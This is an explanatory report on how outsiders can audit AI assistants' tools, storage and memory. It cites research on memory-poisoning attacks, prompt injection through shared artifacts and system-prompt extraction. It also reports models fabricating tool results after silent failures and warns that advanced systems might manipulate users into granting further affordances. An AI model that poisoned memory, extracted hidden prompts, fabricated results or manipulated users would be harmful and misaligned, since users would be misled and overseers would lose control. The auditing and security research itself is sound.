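| | Claude artifacts from chats | Claude Code artifacts | Gemini Canvas apps | ChatGPT Sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
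| **Model access** | Yes, after permission, on the user's plan | Not among the capabilities in the Claude Code guide | Yes, after Google sign-in | Possible with the owner's API key |
| **Outside network** | Own origin only in mid-2026 tests; connectors through claude.ai | Own origin, Google Fonts and five script hosts; connectors through claude.ai | Creators can save data to other services | Outside services with stored keys; private services through tunnels |
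| **Storage** | 100 MB and 25,000 records, plus uploaded files | No backend; browsers cache connector responses | Private or public database; none in Gemini Enterprise | 10 GB database; no fixed limit on files |
| **Who can view** | The author, until they share it | The author, then chosen colleagues, the organisation or anyone with a public link | Anyone with the public link; Drive controls for work accounts | Owner and administrators, then chosen people, the workspace or the public |
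| **Administrator controls** | Can switch off code execution and connected apps | Access by role, connectors, public sharing, retention; audit log | Can manage sharing for work accounts | Creation and publishing by role, plugins, tunnels, outside viewers |

The effects of sharing an app vary by product and plan. Pluto Security found that public links from Claude's paid plans were unguessable and carried instructions for search engines not to index them. On the free plan, a separate publishing option showed the author a warning, then created links that search engines did index. A ChatGPT Site can use a visitor's connected apps only if the Site is private to a workspace and the visitor belongs to that workspace.

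Default settings for company administrators differ between providers, and even between one provider's plans. OpenAI's *Managing ChatGPT Sites for your workspace* says that Sites can use available plugins by default in Business workspaces but not in Enterprise workspaces. If a Site has a tunnel to a private service, both its owner and the person publishing it need a specific permission to make it public.

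### What an artifact can store

Persistent storage is data that an assistant or artifact can read again in a later session. In legacy Claude artifacts, the storage interface let an app read, write, delete or list values under names the app defined. Each operation applied to either personal or shared data. In the lunch app, the votes would be shared and Ben's list of food allergies would be personal.

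In September 2026, Anthropic still listed a storage limit of 20 MB per artifact, for text only. By November, a new artifact could store up to 100 MB of data or 25,000 records, whichever it reached first. An app reaches the record limit first if its records average less than 4 kB. An artifact can also hold up to 5,000 uploaded files with a total size of 1 GB. Only the owner and people in the same organisation who can edit the artifact can upload them. Legacy artifacts keep the 20 MB text-only limit.

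Storage in a legacy artifact doesn't work until the author publishes it, so Ana couldn't have tested how her app saves votes while it was still a draft. If she later unpublishes it, Anthropic permanently deletes all its stored data, including what other people entered. This is good for privacy but bad for an investigation, since an author who takes down a faulty app also destroys the record of what it stored. New artifacts can store data without being public.

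Before someone first uses an artifact with shared storage, Claude warns that others will be able to see their data. But Anthropic points out that whoever builds the artifact decides which data goes in personal storage and which goes in shared storage. Suppose the lunch app saves Ben's allergies in personal storage, then writes a summary of everyone's allergies to shared storage to find a suitable restaurant. Ben's colleagues can now read about his allergies, even though both stores are working as described, because personal storage doesn't protect copies of the data saved elsewhere.

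Google's documentation shows why a specification should cover storage and network access together. If a Gemini Canvas app doesn't share data between users, it keeps the data in a private database that only the person using the app can see or edit. But Google warns on the same help page that the app's creator can see anything people enter. Both statements can be true if the creator's code can also send the data somewhere else, because the database's privacy protection covers only the copy stored there.

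In a multi-user Canvas app, anyone with the public link can read and edit the shared data. A former colleague who kept the link to a Canvas version of the lunch app could change the votes. A specification should therefore list read and write access separately, even where a product grants both together.

### What the assistant itself remembers

An assistant may also have its own memory, separate from the apps it builds. Saved memories are short notes, such as "Ana is vegetarian", that the host adds to the prompt in later conversations. OpenAI began testing these in ChatGPT in February 2024, and in April 2025 it let ChatGPT draw on past conversations more generally. In August 2025, Anthropic gave Claude a tool for searching past chats.

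These two designs leave different traces. If Claude searches for an old chat about restaurants, the transcript can show the query and its results. A saved memory may enter the prompt before Ana types anything, and the reply may reflect it without any tool call, so someone who studies only the tool calls would miss the memory's influence.

Developers who build their own assistants can add memory too. Anthropic's memory tool, released in September 2025, lets Claude request to view, create, edit, rename or delete files in a folder called `/memories`. As with most tools, the developer's software carries out the requests, so the developer decides where the files are stored, how long they last and whether each user has a separate folder. Two products could give Claude the same tool definition but differ in whether they keep customers' notes separate.

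Gemini's memory feature for personal accounts isn't available to work or school accounts, according to Graduate School USA's *Canvas, Memory, and Usage Controls in Gemini*. Someone testing Gemini with a personal account could therefore see stored preferences influence answers in a way that colleagues using work accounts would not.

### How storage complicates an audit

Stored data can affect what an assistant does long after it was saved. Suppose that in March, Ana's assistant summarises an email claiming that her team keeps all calendar events public, and saves this as a note. In May, Ana asks the assistant to add a dentist appointment, and it sets the visibility to public. The call is valid, the tool definition hasn't changed since March, and nothing Ana wrote in May explains why the assistant made the appointment public. An auditor would need the note, the date the assistant saved it and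 the email it came from.

Memory also makes testing harder. If the memory is empty, an auditor can repeat a request and attribute any differences to chance or to a change in the product. But if it may hold any combination of ten notes, the same request could run with 2¹⁰, or 1,024, different memories, which is more than anyone will test. It is more practical to save a copy of the memory with each test, then repeat the request with suspicious notes removed.

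*Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) measured how much damage a corrupted memory can do in assistants that store past requests and reuse them as examples for later ones. The simulated attacker was an ordinary user of the same assistant who could send requests and read replies but couldn't edit the memory directly. In tests with medical records, the attacker tried to make a later question about one patient return another patient's data. The other tests involved online shopping and general knowledge questions. The attacker got a harmful record into memory in over 95% of attempts, and on most of the datasets, over 70% of the targeted requests from later users then went wrong.

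Those results depend on users sharing a memory and on what it already contains. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) repeated this kind of attack on assistants for medical records and found it far less effective when the memory already held legitimate entries, because the assistant could retrieve a genuine example instead of the corrupted one. An attack rate measured on a nearly empty memory is therefore a poor estimate for a product that has been running for a year, though a better one for a product in its first weeks.

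Consumer products usually keep each person's saved memories separate, but data can pass between users in other ways. If a visitor enters text in a ChatGPT Site and the owner later asks ChatGPT to retrieve information from that Site, the visitor's text may appear in the owner's conversation. In Claude Code, colleagues can comment on a shared artifact, and someone with edit access can send a comment to Claude in the author's session. Claude may then reply without further approval, depending on the session's permission settings.

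Anthropic has taken some precautions against instructions in other people's artifacts. When Claude reads one, it normally receives a summary that describes any instructions in the text instead of passing them on. But Claude Code also saves the full source to a file that Claude can open when it needs the exact content, so Claude may still read the original instructions.

Undoing a change is harder once an app has stored data. If the owner of a ChatGPT Site restores an earlier version, OpenAI restores the code but leaves the database and uploaded files as they are, so any bad records remain. A failed attempt to publish can also leave changes in the database. Collaborators with edit access can inspect the live database and publish code that uses the Site's secrets, so an auditor should count them among the people who can reach its data.

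Some Sites also act when nobody is using them. An owner can schedule recurring tasks, which run in the cloud and may read the Site's database. OpenAI doesn't let these tasks use the app access that a visitor approved. If Ben approves, a Site can read his calendar during his visit, but a nightly task can't. The task could still read any appointments that the Site saved to its database while he was there.

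### Code containers and network allowlists

Assistants also run code outside the browser, often in a container, an isolated environment with its own files and processes. Ana might upload a spreadsheet of past lunches and have Claude write and run a program that charts it. A network allowlist limits which hosts the code may contact, roughly as a content security policy does for an artifact. The allowlist applies where the container runs, while the policy applies in each viewer's browser. A specification needs both, because code in a container with no network access can still produce an artifact that can reach the network.

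An allowlist entry usually permits access to a host for any purpose. If a company permits `github.com` so that Claude's code can download a library, the code can also contact strangers' repositories. The strictest setting is no network access, which Claude Code offers for its cloud sessions. In those sessions, Claude Code also asks for approval before Claude reads an artifact, though in some modes an automated classifier can approve the request instead.

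On a user's own machine, file permissions protect less than a container does. On Linux, Claude Code stores its keys in a file that only the user's account can read or write. This stops other users of the computer from reading the keys, but not commands that Claude runs under the same account.

### What a complete specification would state

A product's documented defaults aren't enough for a specification. Anthropic says public sharing of Claude Code artifacts is off by default for organisations, but Pluto Security found it on by default in its own account in mid-2026. The default may have changed in between, as other rules did. Anthropic's June 2026 announcement, *Claude Code now supports artifacts*, ruled out public artifacts. An auditor should record the settings in force on a particular date.

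For Ana's lunch app, a complete specification of access and storage might look like this:

| What to state | Entry for the lunch app |
|---|---|
| Where the code runs and what outside code it loads | Each voter's browser; one charting library at a fixed version |
| Which hosts it can contact, and what enforces the limit | Its own origin and the listed script and font hosts; the browser |
| Which device features it can use | None |
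| Who writes prompts to the model, and who pays | The app's code; the voter |
| Which connected tools it can call, under whose account, and how long approval lasts | Reading calendar events; the voter's account; until the voter turns the tool off |
| What it stores, and who can read, change or delete each kind of data | Votes: everyone on the team; allergies: only the voter |
| Where copies of that data can go | Allergies: into a shared summary without names |
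| What remains after a rollback, unpublishing or deletion | Rollback: all data; deletion of the app: none |
| Which stored text can enter a model's prompt, and who wrote it | Comments, written by any voter |
| What can happen when nobody is using it | Nothing |
| Which settings were in force, and when | Public sharing off, connectors on; 24 November 2026 |

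## How can an outsider learn which tools a product has?

Ana can fill in a table like that because she can read her app's code and settings. For a whole assistant such as Claude, whose host runs mostly on Anthropic's servers, an outsider has to reconstruct the list of tools from documentation, published and leaked prompts, and whatever the model writes when asked.

### What developers publish

Anthropic's *System prompts* is a public archive of the "core" prompts for claude.ai and the Claude apps for iOS and Android. Its entries are dated, so an outsider can see when the wording changed. The archive does not cover products that other companies build on Claude's API. Willison (2026) notes in *Claude's new system prompt really doesn't want to reproduce song lyrics* that the archive also leaves out two of Anthropic's own products, Claude Code and Claude Cowork.

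Anthropic leaves the tool definitions out of this archive. A published prompt can still reveal a tool by mentioning it, but a missing mention doesn't show that the tool is absent. For example, Anthropic's prompt for Claude Fable 5 allowed the model to use a tool named `end_conversation` if a user mistreated it. The prompt for the next version, Fable 5.1, didn't mention the tool, but when Willison asked Fable 5.1 about it, the model gave detailed rules for its use. According to the model, the core prompt is followed by blocks of text about particular tools and features, which vary with what the session has enabled. *What I learned reading Claude's system prompts* describes Anthropic moving some of the work from its prompts into tools, which makes the published prompts a less complete guide.

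Anthropic and xAI both publish prompts for their chat products, although Willison called Anthropic the only major AI lab to do so in April 2026. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) reports that xAI regularly released the full prompts for its Grok products on GitHub. The institute found no such transparency at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba. SourcePulse's *grok-prompts*, a page that tracks xAI's repository, lists prompt templates for the chat assistant, search summaries and the "Grok Explain" feature.

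xAI's record also shows how a published prompt can differ from the one in use. In July 2025, the company blamed a series of antisemitic posts by Grok partly on a line in its system prompt. Willison found that this line had never appeared in the published history, which xAI updated by hand. A published prompt is therefore evidence of what the developer chose to release, and an outsider needs some other evidence that the model received the same text.

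Developers write product documentation for users, so it tends to describe features rather than individual tools. A help page may say that an assistant can search the web without explaining that one tool finds pages and another opens them. Most system cards, in which developers report how they tested a model, cover only the model and not the product around it. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026) found agent-specific cards for only four of the 30 products it studied: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. Even these cover only the setup that the developer tested, which may have changed since.

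An open-source host is much better evidence, because anyone can read the code that assembles the tool definitions. Developers had released the framework or harness, which is roughly the host, for seven of the 30 products, including OpenAI Codex and Google's Gemini CLI. Both companies therefore disclose far more about these agents than about ChatGPT or the Gemini app. The code still shows only the tools built into one version, not those on an MCP server that a user adds later.

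### Asking the model

The simplest method is to ask. Willison (2026), in *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7*, asked Claude to list all its tools, with an exact copy of each description and its parameters. Claude returned 23 names, which fall roughly into six groups:

| What the names suggest | Tools |
|---|---|
| Searching and reading the web | `web_search`, `web_fetch`, `image_search` |
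| Weather, sport, places and recipes | `weather_fetch`, `fetch_sports_data`, `places_search`, `places_map_display_v0`, `recipe_display_v0` |
| Files and shell commands | `bash_tool`, `view`, `create_file`, `str_replace`, `present_files` |
| Past conversations | `recent_chats`, `conversation_search` |
| Finding more tools, apps and connectors | `tool_search`, `search_mcp_registry`, `suggest_connectors`, `recommend_claude_apps` |
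| Questions to the user, messages and visual displays | `message_compose_v1`, `ask_user_input_v0`, `visualize:show_widget`, `visualize:read_me` |

The tool names give a rough idea of what the product can do, from recipes to shell commands, but the name `bash_tool` alone doesn't show what that tool can access. Willison considered the unpublished tool descriptions arguably even more important as documentation than the published prompt.

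An assistant's answer about which tools it has is worth taking seriously because the host puts the tool definitions in the text the model reads, so the model can copy them instead of relying on what it learned in training. This doesn't apply to general questions about the product. Willison (2025) complained that assistants are bad at answering questions about themselves, and pointed out that their training data predates the latest version of their tools. Anthropic addresses this in Claude Code by instructing the model to look up the answers in the online documentation.

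Even when a model has the tool definitions in its prompt, it may omit a tool, invent one or paraphrase a description it was supposed to copy. Few studies have been able to measure these errors, because researchers rarely have the original text. *Just Ask* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared the two for one part of Claude Code, a helper agent that explores files. Someone had already recovered the helper's prompt from the package that users install on their computers. The version obtained from the model scored 0.94 for similarity in meaning to this prompt, where 1 would be a perfect match. The wording differed, but both versions gave the same operating instructions.

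That is an encouraging result for one prompt. The researchers also tested 41 commercial models and counted all of them as successes, but here success meant that a model's answers agreed with one another. Consistent answers can still be wrong, and 11 of the 41 models (26.8%) named the wrong company as their developer.

Longer system prompts are harder to recover accurately. In *Extracting System Prompt of LLM Services in Complex (Agentic) Settings*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested an existing recovery method on 150 prompts at five levels of complexity. The simplest had about 100 tokens and only gave the model a role to play. The most complex came from real products, had 4,000 tokens or more, and included tools and safety rules. The recovered text became gradually less accurate with each level on all five measures. Accuracy also fell when the researchers hid the model's reasoning and tool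 calls and kept only its final answer, as many products do.

Li and colleagues also found that common measures of accuracy can be badly misleading. In their example, the original prompt tells an agent to access a user's calendar, identify upcoming meetings and summarise them. They scored two inaccurate copies on four standard measures of text similarity, each out of 100:

| Recovered text | BLEU | ROUGE-L | METEOR | BERTScore |
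|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the agent to refuse all three steps | 59.11 | 84.00 | 93.79 | 96.72 |
| Describes the same task in other words | 2.54 | 27.27 | 25.30 | 86.53 |

The copy with the opposite meaning scores higher on every measure because it shares more of the original's wording. Tool definitions are especially vulnerable to this kind of error. If a model described the three permitted addresses of `send_team_message` as "an email address", its answer would closely match the original text but omit the only limit on who can receive a message. An auditor should therefore trust a recovered schema less than a recovered tool name.

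### How to check the answer

Repeating the question in new conversations removes some errors. Suppose a model invents a particular tool in 10% of its answers and omits a particular real one in 20%. If an auditor asks three times and the errors are independent, the invented tool has a 0.1³, or 0.1%, chance of appearing in all three lists. The real tool has a 0.2³, or 0.8%, chance of being missing from all three. The auditor can start with the tools that appear in every list, then investigate those that appear in only one or two.

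However, the errors may well not be independent. A model that names the wrong developer because of its training data will probably repeat the error when asked again. The training data may also include descriptions of the model's own tools. Willison published his 23 names in April 2026, and Fable 5.1's training data runs to June 2026. If Fable 5.1 lists the same names, they could come from its prompt or from his blog, via the training data.

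Comparing accounts helps to separate these explanations. If two people on the same plan get the same description of a new tool, word for word, it probably comes from text that both sessions contain. If only the person with a connected calendar gets a calendar tool, the connection is the likely cause. An auditor can also add a test server with a tool definition they wrote and check how accurately the model reproduces it. The result is some evidence of how well the model copies definitions in that product, though it may copy a short test definition more accurately than a long one from the developer.

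A test call provides stronger evidence if the auditor can see its effect outside the conversation. To test `web_fetch`, they can ask Claude to open a page on a server they control and check the server's log. To test a calendar tool, they can check the calendar for the change. The model's reply alone isn't enough, because a confident weather forecast doesn't prove that `weather_fetch` works or that the model got the forecast from it. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, 2026) describes 1,024 test cases in which a model had to call a tool and got back an unusable result. When the tool reported an error, no model made up a value. When the tool reported success but returned something empty, stale or corrupted, the models presented a made-up value as real in up to 45.3% of cases.

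Some products make such checks easier by showing users what the assistant did. Staufer and colleagues found detailed records of actions in 10 of the 30 products they examined, and only a summary of the model's reasoning in another six.

The test should also look like an ordinary task. *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (2026) reports that asking models whether they needed a tool changed whether they called one in up to nearly 50% of samples. A question that requires a web search is therefore a better test than asking the assistant whether it would search.

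A failed test is weaker evidence than a successful one. The model may have chosen another tool, or the user's plan may not include the tool being tested. Models can also fail to notice that a tool is missing. *Benchmarking Failures in Tool-Augmented Language Models* (2025) found that Claude noticed in 70% of cases and Qwen, a model from Alibaba, in about 3%. Those models are now old, but the gap between them is a reason to repeat the test on each new model rather than assume its answers are as reliable as its predecessor's.

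### What leaked prompts add

Leaked prompts can contain the tool sections that developers leave out of the versions they publish. *Highlights from the Claude 4 system prompt* (Willison, May 2025) compares Anthropic's published prompt with a leaked copy from a GitHub collection. The leaked copy begins with the material Anthropic published. This match makes it less likely that the leak is a complete invention, but it doesn't show that the rest is authentic.

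The instructions for the search tool alone came to 6,471 tokens. Claude was instructed to use anywhere from no searches to more than five tool calls depending on the question, and at least five if the user asked for a "deep dive". It was also instructed to use tools for Google Drive, Slack and other services where these were available. The instructions didn't identify the search engine, so a reader couldn't learn from them which company received users' queries.

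Another section gave a supposedly complete list of the software libraries that artifacts could use. Willison knew it was incomplete because he had run artifacts that used a library missing from it. The mistake may have been in Anthropic's original text, in which case even a perfect copy would have misled readers. Leaks also go out of date. Under the same prompt, artifacts could not use any browser storage and Claude had to keep their data in memory, but artifacts now have persistent storage.

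Demand for leaked prompts is high. The GitHub collection *asgeirtj/system_prompts_leaks*, which covered products from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, had 22 contributors and about 70,500 stars in autumn 2026, according to Trendshift. Having many readers may help expose mistakes, but it doesn't establish where a text came from. *The System Prompt Architecture Behind Anthropic's "Mythos" Tier*, a forum post about a leaked prompt for Claude Fable 5, counts 22 tool schemas, one fewer than Willison lists for Opus 4.7. The difference could come from the model, the date, the account settings or a copying error, and an outsider can't tell which from the count alone.

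### Why Claude has no single list of tools

Some differences between lists are not errors at all. Tool search lets a product offer many more tools than it loads into the prompt at the start of a conversation. Suppose Ana has connected her calendar to Claude and asks when she is free on Friday. If the calendar tool is deferred, its definition is not yet in the text that Claude reads, and this is roughly what happens:

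1. Claude calls `tool_search` with a query such as "calendar".
2. The search software looks through the definitions of the deferred tools and returns those that match.
3. Claude can now read the calendar tool's definition and write a call to it.
4. The host has the call carried out in the usual way.

If Claude listed its tools before step 1, it could copy every definition it had exactly and still omit the calendar tool. The published prompt for Opus 4.7 instructs Claude to search for a deferred tool before telling a user that it can't access their location, memory, calendar, files, past conversations or other outside data. Claude's denials are more reliable if it follows this instruction, but the search can still miss the right tool. For example, a search for "calendar" may find a tool for reading events but miss one whose description mentions only "availability".

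Users also change the list themselves. If a product has eight optional connectors that users can turn on or off independently, there are 2⁸, or 256, possible combinations. Users can add MCP servers too, and the tools on a server may differ between users. The list also depends on the user's plan. For example, Google restricts Gemini's memory feature to personal accounts. Developers may also withhold features in some countries.

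The tools available to Claude can depend on the app, model, plan, country, connected services and date, so a useful record includes all of these. It also lists the tools already loaded separately from those found through a search, and gives the search queries. A second auditor who gets a different list can then look for the cause.

### A survey of 30 products

The *2025 AI Agent Index* shows how much outsiders can learn from public information alone. Staufer and colleagues selected 30 widely used products that could perform general tasks with limited human involvement, and recorded 45 fields of information about each, including its tools, memory, approval requirements and sandboxing. They used documentation, websites, papers and demonstrations, and created accounts to explore the products where possible, but did not test them experimentally. The Index describes the products as of 31 December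 2025.

The researchers found no information to enter in 227 of the 1,350 fields, or about 17%. Among the safety fields, 135 of 240 were empty, or 56%, and only Claude Code had information in all eight. The filled fields averaged 14 words, enough to mention "file edits and terminal commands" but too few to set out even the calendar tool's schema. A product can therefore score high for documentation in the Index without publishing its tool definitions.

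Documentation described sandboxing or similar isolation for nine of the 30 products. The other 21 may also have had it, and the Index distinguishes confirmed absence from a lack of public information. The researchers gave companies four weeks to correct their entries, but only four of 30 provided substantive comments. Twenty products supported MCP, so customers could add tools by connecting servers, and even complete documentation from the developer might not list them.

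### Reasons for secrecy and for publication

The first argument for withholding prompts and tool definitions is commercial. Li and colleagues describe system prompts as valuable intellectual property because a competitor who obtains one can copy much of a service at almost no cost. Writing a tool description that a model follows reliably can take a lot of trial and error, and a rival could use it the same day they obtained it.

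The second argument concerns security. Zheng and colleagues point out that a prompt can reveal the exceptions to a product's safety rules. If an attacker learns that a model gives more detailed answers in an educational context, they can pretend to be a teacher. Li and colleagues measured how much a recovered prompt raises the success rate of later attacks, such as prompt injection.

Secrecy offers limited protection, however. When Zheng and colleagues told models not to reveal their prompts, the quality of the recovered text fell by only 6.0%. A more elaborate defence that described known types of attack to the model reduced it by 18.4%. Determined attackers can therefore often obtain a usable copy, while ordinary users have only incomplete documentation. xAI says it leaves Grok's prompts unprotected because users should be able to see what the company asks the model to do. Willison calls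 such prompts a "missing manual" and wants Anthropic and other vendors to publish their tool descriptions as well.

The security argument for secrecy is strongest for rules that detect abuse and weakest for basic facts about a tool, such as its name, arguments and effects. An MCP server already sends those facts to every host that connects to it, and developers of open-source agents publish them in their code. A company could do the same for its chat product and keep its abuse detection private. It would give up some commercial advantage, but users would no longer have to ask the model what it can do and decide whether to believe the answer. Legal duties may also push developers towards disclosure. The EU's code of practice, for example, asks signatories to include the system prompt in their reports on models.

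## How is a list of tools turned into an assessment of what an assistant can do?

Even if an auditor trusts a list of an assistant's tools, such as the 23 names that Claude gave Willison in April 2026, the list doesn't show how much harm the assistant could do or which tools deserve a closer look. To assess this, the auditor can treat each tool as an affordance, which is a resource or opportunity available to an AI system for affecting the world. An internet connection and a large number of users are also affordances.

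### Absolute, contextual and reachable capabilities

*A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing* distinguishes three sets of capabilities. Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation in London, wrote it with catastrophic risks in mind, but the distinction also works for ordinary products.

A system's contextual capabilities (*C*) are the behaviours it could exhibit right now, with the affordances it has. Its reachable capabilities (*R*) also include everything it could do with further affordances that it could eventually make available to itself. Its absolute capabilities (*A*) are all the behaviours it could exhibit given any affordances. Each set contains the one before it, so *C* ⊆ *R* ⊆ *A*.

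Claude can write a well-formed request to delete a calendar event, so deletion is among its absolute capabilities. If the host has loaded only `create_event`, Claude can't delete the event, so deletion isn't a contextual capability. But if the product also has a deferred tool for deleting events, Claude could find it with `tool_search`, which makes deletion a reachable capability. Sharkey and colleagues give the example of a model such as GPT-4, which may be unable to add two six-digit numbers by itself but could get the right answer by using a web browser to open a calculator. An auditor who tested the model's arithmetic without the browser would underestimate what the product can do.

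A new tool doesn't change the model's absolute capabilities, but it enlarges the other two sets and so increases the harm the system could do. Sharkey and colleagues therefore want audits to become more thorough as either absolute capabilities or affordances increase. A mediocre model that can make payments may need a deeper audit than a much better one that can only write text. One of their main recommendations is to audit any decision to expand a system's affordances. This includes the decision to release a system, because they count the number of people it interacts with among its affordances.

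The framework also separates capabilities from propensities, which are tendencies to behave in certain ways. A list of tools contains no evidence about propensities. Two models with the same deletion tool have the same opportunity to delete Ana's calendar, but one may be much more likely to do it by mistake.

Apollo Research later applied the idea to loss of control, which broadly means that people can no longer effectively direct or stop an AI system. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) found no consensus on which capabilities could lead to this, which smaller abilities make up those capabilities, or at what level they become dangerous. They recommend that policymakers work for now on factors outside the model: the deployment context, the affordances, and the permissions, or authorisations to use those affordances. An assistant may have the technical access to read posts on a social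 media site but lack permission to publish any, or have permission to publish but no access to the site.

Stix and colleagues suggest asking whether the task needs each affordance. If it does, they suggest considering every action the affordance could enable and using permissions to rule out as many harmful ones as feasible. They warn that advanced systems might manipulate poorly informed users into granting further affordances, so an assistant could be able to do much more than its list of tools suggests. They also expect these limits to become harder to maintain, because limits make systems less useful and developers will face economic and strategic pressure to relax them.

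### How Stein classified 177,436 tools

An auditor could consider every action of every tool in one product, but could hardly do so for a whole market. In *How are AI agents used?* (2026), Merlin Stein of the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford instead sorted public MCP tools into broad classes. He searched GitHub and Smithery, a registry of MCP servers, and found 73,338 candidates. He then removed duplicates, projects with no GitHub stars, and entries that weren't servers or didn't clearly define any tools. That left 19,388 servers with 177,436 tools, created between November 2024 and February 2026.

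Claude Sonnet 4.5 then classified the tools. The first label is a tool's direct impact. Perception tools access and read data, reasoning tools analyse data or concepts, and action tools change something in the outside world. The second label is generality. A narrow tool works in a constrained environment, such as one company's API, while a general one works in an unconstrained environment, such as the open web. Stein illustrates the six combinations with real servers:

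| | Perception | Reasoning | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Narrow** | Search for tickets on Ticketmaster | Reason through biomedical research questions | Send cryptocurrency through Coinbase |
| **General** | Search the internet | Check any website for accessibility | Control a computer with mouse clicks |

The third label is the stakes of the work a tool supports. Stein based it on O\*NET, a US Department of Labor database that divides occupations into 18,796 tasks. That list was too long for one prompt, so to match a tool to a task, the model first chose one of 12 broad categories, then one of about 33 clusters within it, and finally one of about 47 tasks. Each task belongs to an occupation, and in an O\*NET survey, workers in each occupation rated the effect of their decisions on other people and on their employer's reputation or finances. Stein counts scores below 50 out of 100 as low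 stakes, 50 to 75 as medium and above 75 as high.

A tool's stakes rating therefore depends on the occupation it is matched to, not on what the tool does. A tool that can wipe a company's database would probably count as medium-stakes, because it would match an IT occupation such as systems administration. Conversely, Stein found that tools for high-stakes occupations usually support less critical tasks, such as processing medical images but not authorising prescriptions.

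#### How well people agreed with the classifier

To check the labels, Stein recruited 14 people with a master's degree or doctorate in machine learning. Each labelled 100 servers or tools without seeing the model's answers. He reports how often they agreed with the model and Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement among several raters that is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.

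| Label | Agreement with the model | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Direct impact of a tool | 81% | 0.7 |
| Broad task category of a tool | 74% | 0.57 |
| Generality of a server | 72% | 0.3 |
| Payment autonomy of a server | 83% | 0.42 |

The direct impact label has the best support. Random errors at that rate would blur the shares of perception and action tools, but they wouldn't produce a large rise over time. The generality label has much weaker support. It has only two options, so people guessing at random would already agree with the model about half the time if both classes were equally common. Stein considers the choice among 18,796 individual tasks even less reliable, and reports task results only for the 12 broad categories and for occupations.

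#### What the study found

Software development and other IT work accounted for 67% of the tools, and servers intended mainly for this work accounted for 90% of downloads. Action tools made up 36% of the published tools, but their share of usage rose from 27% in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. Among servers from registered companies, that share rose from 21% to 71%. Stein attributes the rise mainly to general tools for controlling browsers and computers. General tools grew from 41% to 50% of downloads, and 94% of the downloads of general servers involved action tools.

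Stein also tried the method out with the UK's financial authorities, as part of a collaboration between the AI Security Institute and the Bank of England. One of the authorities' concerns is that agents might make risky payments, for example in cryptocurrencies, which have less oversight and fewer ways to reverse a transaction. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded each server's payment autonomy from 0 to 4:

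| Grade | What the server can do |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing related to payments |
| 1 | Read information, such as invoices or past payments |
| 2 | Create a payment request or link |
| 3 | Pay through another company, such as Stripe or PayPal |
| 4 | Pay directly, for example on a blockchain |

The number of servers with payment tools grew from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. These counts don't measure how much money agents moved, but they may give regulators an early warning. For example, an unofficial Google Calendar server appeared on GitHub in December 2024, before Anthropic and OpenAI added calendar tools to their own products in April and August 2025. Stein recommends using the counts to decide whom to interview and which usage data to request.

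#### Public tools and downloads

The study covers only public servers. It leaves out companies' internal tools and anything developers built but didn't publish, so Stein regards its results as a lower bound on what agents can do.

The usage figures are also limited because they count downloads, which record installations rather than calls, and Stein could match only 3,854 of the 19,388 servers to download data. The count rises when a developer installs a server on a new virtual machine, even if no model ever uses it, but it misses ready-made connectors switched on in claude.ai, which an assistant may use every day. Stein warns that the figures may mostly show what developers are trying out. IT tools made up 90% of the downloads but 80% of the uses that Smithery recorded, which suggests a modest bias towards developers.

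Downloads are also counted per server, while direct impact is labelled per tool, so Stein counts each installation as one use of every tool on the server. Suppose a browser-control server has 20 action tools, five perception tools and 100 installations, and a search server has one perception tool and 1,000 installations. This method counts 2,000 uses of action tools and 1,500 of perception tools. Action tools make up 57% of usage, although 91% of the installations are of the search server. If browser-control servers tend to have many tools, part of the rise to 65% may come from this counting method.

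The labels depend on what developers wrote, because the model read documentation and nobody ran the tools. In one of the sample answers in Stein's instructions to the model, a server with almost no documentation gets a payment grade of 0, on the assumption that it has nothing to do with payments. That is reasonable for a cautious count of payment servers, but an auditor of a single product should record an undocumented tool as unknown.

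### Classifying a dozen of Claude's tools

Stein's labels can also organize a single product's list. The table below applies the first two labels to 12 of the tool names from April 2026. Stein assigns generality to whole servers, but these tools are built into Claude, so each tool has its own generality label here.

| Tool | Likely impact | Generality | What the name leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
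| `web_search` | Perception | General | Which company receives the query |
| `web_fetch` | Perception | General | Whether it can open any address |
| `weather_fetch` | Perception | Narrow | Which service learns the location |
| `create_file` | Action | General | Where the file goes and how long it lasts |
| `bash_tool` | Action | General | Which machine, network and accounts it can use |
| `view` | Perception or action | General | Which folders it can read |
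| `conversation_search` | Perception or reasoning | Narrow | How far back it can search |
| `tool_search` | Perception or reasoning | Narrow | Which tools it can find |
| `suggest_connectors` | Reasoning or action | Narrow | Whether it only recommends a connector or also starts the connection |
| `str_replace` | Reasoning or action | General | Whether it edits a file or just returns the changed text |
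| `message_compose_v1` | Reasoning or action | Unclear | Whether it drafts a message or sends it |
| `recipe_display_v0` | None fits well | Narrow | Whether it also looks up the recipe |

The names of seven of the 12 tools aren't enough to determine their direct impact. The tool's description, which Stein's model had and this exercise doesn't, would easily resolve some of these cases. If the description of `message_compose_v1` states that the user has to press "send", the tool only drafts. In other cases the classes overlap. Stein gives `read_file` as an example of a perception tool, but his instructions to the model also list file operations under action, so two careful people could disagree about `view` even with its full definition. `conversation_search` could count as a database query, which is perception, or as memory, which Stein's scheme puts under reasoning.

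The stakes are even harder to judge from tool names, because people use a general assistant for all kinds of work. The same shell command might sort holiday photos or a hospital's patient records, yet `bash_tool` would probably be matched to an IT occupation and rated medium-stakes. Labels based on occupation work much better for a server built for stock traders than for Claude.

`tool_search` and `suggest_connectors` are the reason that Claude's reachable capabilities, in Sharkey and colleagues' terms, may exceed its contextual ones. An auditor therefore needs to find out first what these two tools can add to the list. Ranking the list by direct impact might put them near the bottom, because neither changes a file or contacts a stranger.

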